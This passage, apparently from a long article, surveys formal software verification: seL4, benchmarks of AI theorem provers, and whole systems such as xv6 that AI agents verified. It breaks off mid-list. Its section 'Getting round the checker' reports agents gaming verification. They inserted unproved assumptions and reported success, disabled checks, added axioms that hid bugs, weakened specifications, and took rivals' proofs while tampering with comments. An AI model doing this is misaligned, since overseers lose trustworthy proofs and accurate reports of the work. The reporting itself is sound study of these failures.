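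Anjana Rajan argued more generally, in a keynote abstract for the seL4 (2026) summit, that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. Regulators are nevertheless starting to recognise such proofs. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, reported at the summit that a draft European security standard for operating systems now includes formal verification. Without it, the makers of a verified kernel would also have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors.

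### How verified software has held up

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 against professional attackers in its HACMS programme. Boeing put the kernel on the mission computer of an autonomous helicopter, where it separated flight planning and other critical software from a virtual machine running Linux. A team of attackers received full control of the Linux machine, as if they had already broken into it, but couldn't get out of it or disrupt the rest of the system. The same team had successfully attacked the original versions of the programme's vehicles. Klein and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the helicopter secure, but it suggests that the proof's assumptions were realistic enough for the proof to be useful in practice.

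In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah published their tests of CompCert and other C compilers using Csmith, a program that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in compilers such as GCC and LLVM. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover, including the front end that reads the source code. After the developers fixed these, the researchers found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code in about six years of processor time spent testing.

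Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet and two research systems verified in Coq, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, wrote test cases and disturbed the network and file system on purpose. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to its surroundings | 0 | 8 | 3 |
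| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the bugs in the linking code came from wrong assumptions about the network. Verdi's code relied on one call to the operating system returning a client's entire request, and crashed when only part of it had arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with an old value.

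IronFleet had a subtler specification bug. The program carried out each request only once, even if it received duplicates, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection, and the program still passed verification. The developers already knew about the omission and disagreed that it was a bug, because they thought applications could remove duplicates themselves. But someone relying on the proof could easily have assumed that it covered this protection.

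Another IronFleet bug could make the whole verification meaningless. If the solver crashed, the build tool failed to detect the error message and reported success, even for a program with an obviously false claim. A separate bug in the distributed package made the solver crash.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for mistakes in the protocols for more than eight months and found none. They also sampled 555 bugs reported within a year in four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of those were in the protocols. These systems are larger and have far more users, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the edges. A testing tool they built for those edges detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

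## Benchmark tests of AI provers

Labour was the main cost of proofs like seL4's, and AI provers are meant to automate that labour. In an AI prover, a language model writes proof steps and a proof checker checks them. Researchers test these provers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

### How an AI prover works

Some provers build a proof one step at a time. In Isabelle, the proof system behind seL4, each step transforms a list of remaining goals, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained small language models on 181,887 examples of goals from seL4 proofs, each with the step that people took next. Their prover then searches for new proofs as follows:

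1. It picks up to five of the most promising goal lists found so far, and the model proposes 128 possible next steps for each.
2. Isabelle tries every step. If it rejects one, a repair program substitutes a common proof command or a lemma with a similar name, and Isabelle tries again.
3. Other tools look for duplicates and for counterexamples to the new goals. The prover discards any goal list that has either.
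4. The prover ranks the remaining lists by how probable the model considered the steps that led to them, and returns to step 1.
5. If the search runs out of attempts, Isabelle's standard automatic tool, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the proof from the 16 best lists.

Larger models work more like human programmers. An agent drafts a whole proof, runs the checker, reads the error messages and revises the draft. It can also split a hard proof into lemmas. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system in which an agent can delegate lemmas to other agents, which can delegate in turn. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

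Error messages make a large difference. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for proofs about 200 programs. The model solved 20.5% with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its last proof and the errors.

### A neural network as the proof

Neural model checking uses a neural network as the certificate that a hardware design satisfies a property written in temporal logic. Mirco Giacobbe, Daniel Kroening, Abhinandan Pal and Michael Tautschnig introduced the method in 2024.

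As in ordinary model checking, an automaton runs alongside the system, and any run that violates the property must visit certain marked states infinitely often. The network gives every combined state a score that can't fall below zero. If no step raises the score, and every step from a marked state lowers it by at least one, no run can visit marked states infinitely often, so the property holds. For a warehouse robot that must eventually reach its shelf, the score could be the number of moves left.

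The network learns from random runs of the design. A solver then searches all possible steps, including steps absent from training, for one that breaks the rules. If it finds none, the proof is valid, however the network was trained. On a set of standard hardware designs, the method outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers. But the solver has to analyze the circuit and the network together, which is practical only for small networks, and some designs may have no small network that works as a certificate.

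### Tests on seL4

He and colleagues tested their prover on seL4 theorems kept out of its training data. Using a seven-billion-parameter model, it proved 77.6% of them, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. However, the theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the total lines in the human proofs of the test theorems.

The two figures differ because the prover mostly solved theorems with short proofs. The published totals imply that the human proofs average about three lines for the theorems it solved and about 17 for the rest. It solved only around 20% of the 393 theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines. Effort in the seL4 project was roughly proportional to proof length, so the share of lines is a better measure of the labour saved.

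He and colleagues also estimate that the prover would save 79.8% of human effort if people wrote the first part of each proof where necessary. But this estimate gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line proof, and 77.6 of the 79.8 points come from theorems the prover solved alone. Even when given the first 90% of every human proof, the prover completed only 86% of the theorems.

In the two test sets with records of search depth, 96% of the failed searches got more than ten steps deep before running out of attempts. About 61% of Isabelle's error messages in failed proofs were about lemmas, commands or constants that didn't exist in that context.

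*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler approach, AutoReal, which writes a whole proof without feedback from Isabelle. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, it proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems, or 52%. The accepted proofs average only about two steps. AutoReal proved 28% of the theorems in the category about whether the C code refines its specification.

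AutoReal also received the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof of each theorem. On a subset of 105 theorems, it solved 57 with this help and 24 without it. Someone proving a new theorem would have to find the relevant lemmas first. Both teams used small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, so these scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could do on seL4.

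### Benchmarks for verified code

Other benchmarks require a proof about a given program, or both the program and its proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. They also reported that scores on DafnyBench, an older test of Dafny proofs, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved. The best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

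Scores rose quickly in 2026. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) and *P³* (2026) give results on Verina, a set of 189 small Lean tasks. VeriContest has about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust, which Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated into Lean in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Lwin tested agents on 100 theorems from VeriSoftBench, which draws on existing Lean projects such as compiler proofs.

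| Benchmark | Model | Date of result | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Nine models combined | September 2025 | 25% | *Agent-Guided Tree Search* |
| Verina | Claude Opus 4.7 | August 2026 | 68–75% | *P³* |
| Verina | Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver | October 2026 | 100% | Ganguly and colleagues |
| VeriContest, proofs only | GPT-5.5, one attempt | May 2026 | 14% | Xie and colleagues |
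| VeriContest, proofs only | Claude Opus 5.5, up to 40 checks | October 2026 | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 theorems | Claude and GPT models in Claude Code and Codex | October 2026 | 93–100% | Lwin |

Some of this progress comes from differences in the tests rather than from better models. In *P³*, the agents had to write the Verina programs as well as the proofs, while EasyProver received fixed statements and could either prove or refute each one. On VeriContest, Opus 5.5 had many chances to correct its proofs and used Lean instead of Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 49, with up to ten attempts at each problem.

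Scores also depend on the coding tool that runs the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 of the VeriSoftBench theorems in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode. Some of the projects surrounding the theorems contain unproved lemmas. When Lwin rejected proofs that relied on those lemmas or on computations outside the kernel, the scores of 93 to 100 fell to between 82 and 89.

The VeriContest run produced 1,325 proofs in about 35 hours for $1,792, or about $1.35 per proof. The agents proved every theorem in the hardest group, at about three times the cost per proof of the easiest group. The programs were small, however, with a median length of 33 lines.

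As older benchmarks became saturated, Ganguly and colleagues generated a harder one, AEGIS, from Rust programs translated into Lean. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Some of the rest may be impossible to prove, because the AI that wrote the statements was asked to make some of them false.

### Long proofs and deep chains of lemmas

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested provers on 849 functions and lemmas from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a storage system. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of them when it could use the statements of the human-written helper lemmas. When the researchers removed these statements from the 460 tasks that had them, the model's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost per task rose to $52.

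The drop was much larger for Anvil's controller, which manages programs running on groups of computers. Its human-written proofs rely on long chains of lemmas. Opus 4.5 proved 83% of the controller's tasks with the helper statements, but only 41% of the tasks that remained after the statements were removed, at an average cost of $96 each. One obstacle was finding an invariant stronger than the property to be proved, as in the warehouse with reservations. In one case, the model stopped without a proof after spending more than $500.

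*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of depth more directly. Its benchmark has 43 multi-module Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. In a second test, they received the code and wrote only the proofs.

Ye and colleagues took complete solutions by GPT-5.5 and counted how many layers of helper lemmas each specification needed. They then looked at how seven other runs, mostly by weaker agents, had done on the same specifications:

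| Layers of helper lemmas | Proved when writing code and proof | Proved when code was supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Four or more | 50.6% | 39.1% |

This comparison leaves out the projects that GPT-5.5 couldn't finish, so it may understate how hard deep proofs are.

GPT-5.5 proved 87% of all specifications in the main test but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Its failures were clustered within projects. If they had been independent, the agent would have completed almost no projects of average size, which is 63 specifications. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left, typically because several depended on the same few invariants that the agent never found. In such cases, retrying individual proofs is unlikely to help, but finding one missing invariant could make many of the remaining proofs possible.

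Newer models may well do better on these tests. Opus 5.5's perfect score on VeriContest shows that the success rate doesn't have to fall as problems get harder, at least on small programs. For whole projects, the best evidence from these benchmarks suggests that success falls as proofs need more layers.

### Had the models seen the proofs?

Many benchmark proofs are public, so they may be in a model's training data. He et al. found that among one- and two-line proofs, only 16.7% of their prover's proofs were identical to the human versions, and that longer proofs were less similar. This doesn't rule out memorization, because a model can reproduce the key lemma from its training data and write the rest differently.

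Unpublished proofs are a better test of whether models rely on memory. When Yang and colleagues began their experiments, the code and proofs of the operating system Atmosphere, one of their eight systems, weren't public. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks, about the same as on the whole benchmark. Models also completed 33 proofs in an operating-system project that human experts had not yet finished. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the success, though it may help on particular tasks. No Lean proofs of the VeriContest theorems existed before the October run, but Opus 5.5 could have seen the public Verus proofs and remembered their invariants.

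### Who writes the specification?

Most of the high scores come from tests that supply the specification. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 6.8% of VeriContest problems, with one attempt at each, when it had to write the specification, the program and the proof. A pipeline of seven agents using Claude Opus 4.7 later reached 7.8% on the benchmark's LeetCode problems. Neither result came from the models that later solved the proof-only version.

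The supplied specifications can also be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of verified Lean programs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

A score for "verified" programs can mean very little if the verifier doesn't check what the programs return. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating verified programs and ran it on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no condition on their output. Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not that these programs return the right answer. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to the separate specification, although this stricter count also excludes some useful conditions that programmers write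 directly. Vempaty and colleagues built a seven-agent pipeline that requires this reference, but 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks.

### Isolated lemmas and whole systems

A benchmark theorem taken from a finished project also comes with much of the work done. In the seL4 and VeruSAGE tests, people had already designed the system, divided its proof into lemmas and corrected false statements. A prover that receives the final lemmas skips much of the work on invariants that the seL4 team had to do.

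Vero comes closer to the real task because agents must build their own lemmas and keep a whole project consistent, but it still supplies the specifications and the interfaces between modules. Yang and colleagues point out that their results are no evidence that models can turn a goal for a whole system into the right specifications for its parts while also fixing bugs in the code.

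## Whole systems verified by AI agents

Since late 2025, several teams have had agents write the proofs for whole systems, and often the code and specifications too. Most of the evidence comes from the people who ran these projects. It is less controlled than a benchmark score, but closer to what engineers do.

### Security software in SPARK

Philipp's collection of security software has 77,700 lines of SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. AI agents wrote nearly all of it. A tool called GNATprove turns the code and its contracts into proof obligations and passes them to automatic solvers. All 49,280 obligations have proofs. The solvers could not settle a few of them, so an agent wrote those proofs in Isabelle.

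The agent started from a published standard, wrote tests, contracts and code, and ran GNATprove. When a proof obligation failed, it had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant or a limit of the solver. After each project it added what it had learned to an instruction file for the next one. Philipp gave strategic hints and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agent's code or proofs. A switch from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, made no visible difference to quality.

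Some modules are proved functionally correct, meaning that the code computes what a mathematical model specifies. Others are proved only to be free of run-time errors, which is a weaker guarantee.

| Module | Lines of code | Proof obligations | Functionally correct | Only free of run-time errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | SHA-2, SHA-3, AES, X25519 | Ed25519 and all post-quantum schemes |
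| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Parsing of certificates and web requests | Code that handles signatures |
| TLS 1.3 and messaging client | 15,000 | 3,496 | – | All |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 6,700 | 2,039 | – | All |
| SSH, for remote logins | 3,800 | 1,190 | – | All |
| Hash map, with human-written code and contracts | 1,800 | 5,039 | All | – |

The hash map has almost three proof obligations per line and the SSH code has about one for every three lines, because proving what a program computes takes many more obligations than proving that it never crashes. None of the communication protocols has a proof that it follows its standard. Much of the collection therefore has the kind of guarantee that Astrée gave the Airbus software, which rules out crashes, rather than a proof of functional correctness like seL4's.

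Three modules, the encryption schemes ML-KEM and FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype, took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the six weeks, or about 240 hours, that a junior SPARK developer needed for a similar implementation. The developer took 40 times as long, or about 20 times if Philipp's review and the work on the instruction file are included. This comparison involves only one inexperienced developer, and both versions were proved only to be free of run-time errors, so it gives little idea of how much agents would save on a proof like seL4's.

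The proofs missed some serious faults. The SSH standard requires both computers to derive their encryption keys by hashing, in order, a shared secret, a summary of the opening exchange, a label for the key, and a session number. The agent's code put the label before the summary. GNATprove accepted this because no contract specified the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent program, worked because it depends only on the summary, but the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense. Two computers running the agent's code would have derived the same wrong keys, so testing the program against itself would not have exposed the mistake.

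The FrodoKEM fault was similar. The scheme comes in several sizes, and the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The code never crashed, so it passed every obligation. It also passed the official tests for the smallest size but failed those for the larger sizes.

### A Unix kernel

The most ambitious result since August 2026 is a proof of xv6, a small Unix operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it with Claude agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4, but it does several things the seL4 proof leaves out. It runs on many processor cores at once, accepts interrupts while the kernel itself is running, and contains a file system that must survive power failures. The developers of xv6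 did not design it for verification.

The proof covers the kernel's machine code running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. In the model, eight cores, a disk and other devices take tiny steps in any order, and the power can fail at any moment. There are too many possible orders for any search to list, so the proof uses separation logic, in which each piece of memory has one owner at a time. Code on one core may touch only what it owns, so the proof can treat each function as if it ran alone. Shared data belongs to a lock. A core that takes the lock gains ownership of the data and can assume an invariant about it, which it must restore before releasing the lock.

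The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers four other commands, many ways of combining them, and files that persist after a restart. The kernel stays intact even if the user runs an unverified program in a sandbox. However, the theorem is a safety property, so a computer that never prints anything satisfies it. It doesn't cover whether one program can spy on another, and it assumes that memory behaves in a more orderly way than the RISC-V standard requires.

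The xv6 project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus server rental. Two people working every day would have spent about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proofs specific to seL4. The theorems differ, and the xv6 project built on a processor model and a logic that others had spent years developing, but the saving in labor is still large.

The proof is much longer than seL4's. The agents wrote 1.27 million lines in Rocq (formerly Coq), or about 190 lines of proof for each line of xv6, compared with 19 for seL4. This is partly because the xv6 proof goes down to individual instructions. It is also because the agents often spelled out every step where a human would have used an automatic search, since spelled-out steps are faster to check.

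Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. They found that agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at inventing abstractions. For the file system, the agents wrote specifications about the contents of individual disk blocks and could not finish until the researchers made them reason about files and directories. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal, and the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. The Vero results also fit this pattern of agents stalling on a missing idea, since failures there clustered around a few undiscovered invariants.

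Repairing the proof after a change now takes little work. Any edit to xv6 moves its machine code around and breaks proofs throughout the project. The team moved to a new version of the code 26 times, and for the 25 updates with surviving records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12 hours. Most of the edits were small, so they are an easier test than the new features that took the seL4 team months.

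The work also exposed 13 bugs, ten of them in the kernel. In one, the kernel did not clear the processor's instruction cache before starting a program, so a core could execute old instructions from an earlier program. The developers had tested xv6 on QEMU, an emulator that doesn't reproduce this behaviour of real processors.

### Other programs and their costs

Several reports come from users of F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes two systems, each with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. One is a garbage collector (the part of a language's runtime that reclaims unused memory) that can replace the original in OCaml 4.14.0. The other implements the encryption protocol TLS 1.3 and can exchange data with OpenSSL.

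In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) tested how much verified code AI agents could produce from plain English instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose 52 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook, implemented them and proved them correct, without Swamy writing a line. The agents produced the first 10,000 lines quickly, and Swamy spent most of the following month getting them to criticise and improve their own specifications.

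*Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) covers smaller jobs, such as verified data structures for a standard library. Human experts described each problem, reviewed the specifications that the agents wrote, and occasionally supplied a key invariant. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Paraskevopoulou guided the agent but wrote none of the proof. The agent used the proof of a closely related stage as a template, and human experts had spent several months on that proof.

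A June 2026 talk by Lean's developers lists more projects:

- Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies. Working out how to reason about function calls took two days.
- Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying it in Lean. A tool called Aeneas translates the ordinary Rust code that engineers write, and the proofs have to keep up as they optimise it. Son Ho, who works on the project, said: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."
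- Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean organisation plan to verify the protocol and the Rust code of the Signal messaging app. They call the project Signal Shot.

The speed of the proof tools is a problem for a system as large as Signal, and better AI alone doesn't solve it. Andres Erbsen of Google reproduced the problem in a toy program that repeats the same two assignments n times. With Lean's standard framework for automating proofs, the time needed to verify the program grew faster than n. The developers built a new framework, SymM, for which the time grows in proportion to n up to at least 1,000 repetitions. They say verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow without SymM.

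Agents also rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, as lean-zip, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the work took about 660 Claude Code sessions. The table lists the available figures, with dashes for missing ones.

| System | Size | Time | Money | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK collection | 77,700 lines of code | 16 hours of supervision for three modules | €150 for those modules | Strategy and review |
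| xv6 | 6,657 lines of code, 1.27 million of agent-written Rocq | 102 days | Under $3,000, plus servers | Overall plan, abstractions, 6,058 prompts |
| Textbook algorithms | Over 100,000 lines in total | About a month | – | Prompts, review of specifications |
| OCaml garbage collector | Over 100,000 lines in total | – | – | No lines of code or proof |
| TLS 1.3 in F* | Over 100,000 lines in total | – | – | – |
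| *Proofs Promptly* | Thousands of lines | Two weeks, three experts | – | Problem descriptions, review, a few invariants |
| Move borrow checker | 39,000 lines of Lean | 27 working days | – | New proof strategies |
| lean-zip | – | About two months | – | – |
| SymCrypt and Signal | Unfinished | – | – | – |

### How much labour did the agents save?

Most figures for the time saved compare a real project with an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. Sergey spent 27 working days on work estimated at five to six months, a saving of a factor of four or five. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that their case studies would have taken roughly half a year by hand. The saving is a factor of about four if they mean half a year for one person, or 13 if they mean half a year for all three experts. Both estimates come from people who had just seen the agents succeed, and nobody did the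 same work by hand.

There is one careful comparison of agent and human proofs, in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026). An agent re-proved a library that people had already verified, without changing any contract. Its proofs took 27,993 lines, compared with 33,502 for the human proofs. The agent's proofs rely more heavily on automatic solvers, so their shorter length isn't necessarily an improvement, and it doesn't measure the hours saved.

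Selection bias is a bigger problem. Teams that give up after three months seldom write a paper about it, and journals and conferences have little interest in such papers. Philipp's only abandoned attempt was a brief one to prove that P differs from NP. The xv6 report describes dead ends with unusual frankness, but that project also succeeded. The people involved are also verification experts, who know when to stop an agent and what to ask for next. These reports therefore show that agents can fully verify certain systems of up to about 10,000 lines, and can prove systems several times that size free of run-time errors, but they don't show how often an ordinary team would succeed. Signal Shot should be more informative because its organisers named the target in advance, so a failure would be visible.

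### Getting round the checker

Agents sometimes passed the verifier's checks without proving the code. When the agent could not prove some obligations in Philipp's first attempt at ML-KEM, it inserted "pragma Assume", a command that makes GNATprove accept a fact without proof, and then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade the command in the instruction file. The agent later switched off verification for many pieces of code, which had much the same effect. Philipp could not ban that setting entirely because some code, such as code for network access, legitimately needs it, so a human has to check each use.

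The xv6 agents did similar things. While verifying the function that allocates space for a new file's record, one agent altered the kernel and added an axiom that hid a bug it had not noticed. Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications to make the proofs easier. The researchers responded by putting each specification in its own file, separate from the proof, to make clear to the agents what they should not change.

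The researchers learned of another problem only when they asked whether any work remained. An agent pointed to a note that the agents had written deep in a long design document, where nobody had read it. They had recorded that the theorem about surviving crashes was empty. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart, so it guaranteed nothing about saved files.

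Competition can make this worse. *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes four agents that earned tokens for proving theorems from a topology textbook. An agent could pay to reserve a theorem for a day. One agent replaced and finished another's nearly complete 3,716-line proof, which its author had not reserved, and collected the reward. Another found an older, more permissive version of the proof checker. Agents also tampered with comments in the files, including comments about reservations. Together, the four agents produced roughly 39,000 lines a day, compared with about 7,000 for a single agent.

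Rocq and Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes any added axiom. The xv6 project runs this check automatically. But the crash theorem would have passed the check, because the defect was in the theorem's statement.

### Bugs found after verification

The list of axioms also matters when the tool itself has a bug. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and accepting the result. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in this feature that the security company Trail of Bits found with the help of GPT-5.6. Lean's logical definition of extracting one byte from an extremely distant position in a text gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Lean would "prove" any statement from that contradiction.

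The mistake was not in Lean's kernel, and any proof that uses compiled code this way has an extra axiom in the list of axioms it depends on. Lean's developers fixed the worst part within about three hours and the rest within five days. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it could not have relied on this mistake.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a more direct test of lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. Over 19 hours, the agent ran the program 105 million times on damaged or hostile files. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

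It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. A request for an enormous block of memory made a number wrap around, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes and then wrote past the end. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve the space. As with CompCert and IronFleet, the bugs were outside what the proofs covered.

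### Why mathematics has gone further

Agents have written much longer proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, containing 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans contributed to the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents what to do next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded on a platform that maps which theorems depend on which and, like the xv6 project, stores statements and proofs in separate files.

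The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalised the classification in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project found a problem in the published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to take another route.

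Even specialists did not expect this so soon. A Chinese team had used AI to formalise four important theorems on the way to the classification, including the odd-order theorem, which had earlier taken 15 people six years. On 3 September 2026, less than eight weeks before Axiom published the full classification, 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, quoted a team member as saying that it was still a huge distance away.

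Proof length is therefore no longer the main obstacle for systems of seL4's size, though it could still be for much larger ones. If proof length grows with the square of code size, as the seL4 measurements suggest, 43 million lines of proof would be enough for a program of about 140,000 lines of code, roughly 16 times the size of seL4. A modular program could be larger. These figures are only a rough guide, because a line of mathematics isn't equivalent to a line of software proof.

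The mathematics projects also had two advantages that software projects usually lack. Both followed a published human proof, whereas the xv6 agents and their supervisors had to work out most of the invariants themselves. And the statements to be proved were settled in advance. Fermat's Last Theorem, first stated more than 350 years ago, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The classification takes thousands of lines to state, but mathematicians agree on what those lines should mean.

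The main theorem about xv6 depends on roughly 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended it twice between September and October 2026, to cover more commands and less orderly memory. They also ran 77 tests on an emulator and two processor designs, and found 35 discrepancies with their model. For example, the model's disk carried out requests in order, but the emulator's did not always.

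Other parts of the specification were matters of choice. The search program grep used to stop without warning at any line of 1,023 bytes or more. The corrected version continues past such a line but never reports a match in it. The researchers accepted this behavior, which another engineer might call a bug, because they did not want the program to use unlimited memory.

When agents write the specifications, someone also has to notice what is missing. Kruskal's algorithm is supposed to connect a network using the set of links with the lowest total weight. But an AI-compiled catalogue of what has been proved about Swamy's textbook algorithms lists only that its result is a "forest", a set of links with no loops. If that is the whole specification, a program that selects no links would satisfy it. Swamy estimates that the collection has around 5,000 lines of specification for people to check,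 and thinks making such checks easier is perhaps the field's most important open problem.

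## Proofs about neural networks

The agents that verified xv6 could work from rules that programmers had deliberately put into the code. A trained neural network has no such rules, and no narrow interfaces where an engineer could divide the proof. In a monograph on analysing networks with abstract interpretation, Singh (2025) notes that the research problems for network analysers have differed significantly from those for program analysers.

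Even the specification is usually a substitute for what people want. Nobody has a formula for pictures of empty warehouse cells, so researchers mostly verify local robustness, meaning that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. If a picture shows an occupied cell, the network must not switch to "empty" when each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most of the field's work concerned properties of this kind for images. A robust network can still misclassify the next picture the camera takes if that picture isn't nearly identical to one already checked.

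Local robustness is hard to check because a ReLU neuron, which replaces a negative sum with 0, acts like an if-statement. A network can have millions of neurons, and most of them can affect every output.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), y = a − b.

The two neurons always agree, so y is always 0. The specification is that y never exceeds 0.25.

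The quickest method bounds each neuron's value with an interval. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is true but useless, because the calculation ignores that a and b depend on the same x.

Linear relaxation keeps part of that connection. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies below the straight line (x + 1)/2 and above both 0 and x. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x),

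which is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5. That is still too high to prove the specification.

The remaining step is to split the problem at x = 0. If x is at least 0, both neurons output x, and y = x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, both output 0, and y is 0 again. The two cases together prove that y never exceeds 0.25.

One split was enough here because both neurons switch at the same point. In general, a neuron is undecided if its sum is positive for some allowed inputs and negative for others, and n undecided neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 undecided neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid exponential growth on every network. Verification in practice therefore depends on how many cases a tool can skip.

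### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It combines linear bounds with splitting, roughly as follows:

1. An attack program searches for a counterexample, since one bad input settles the question.
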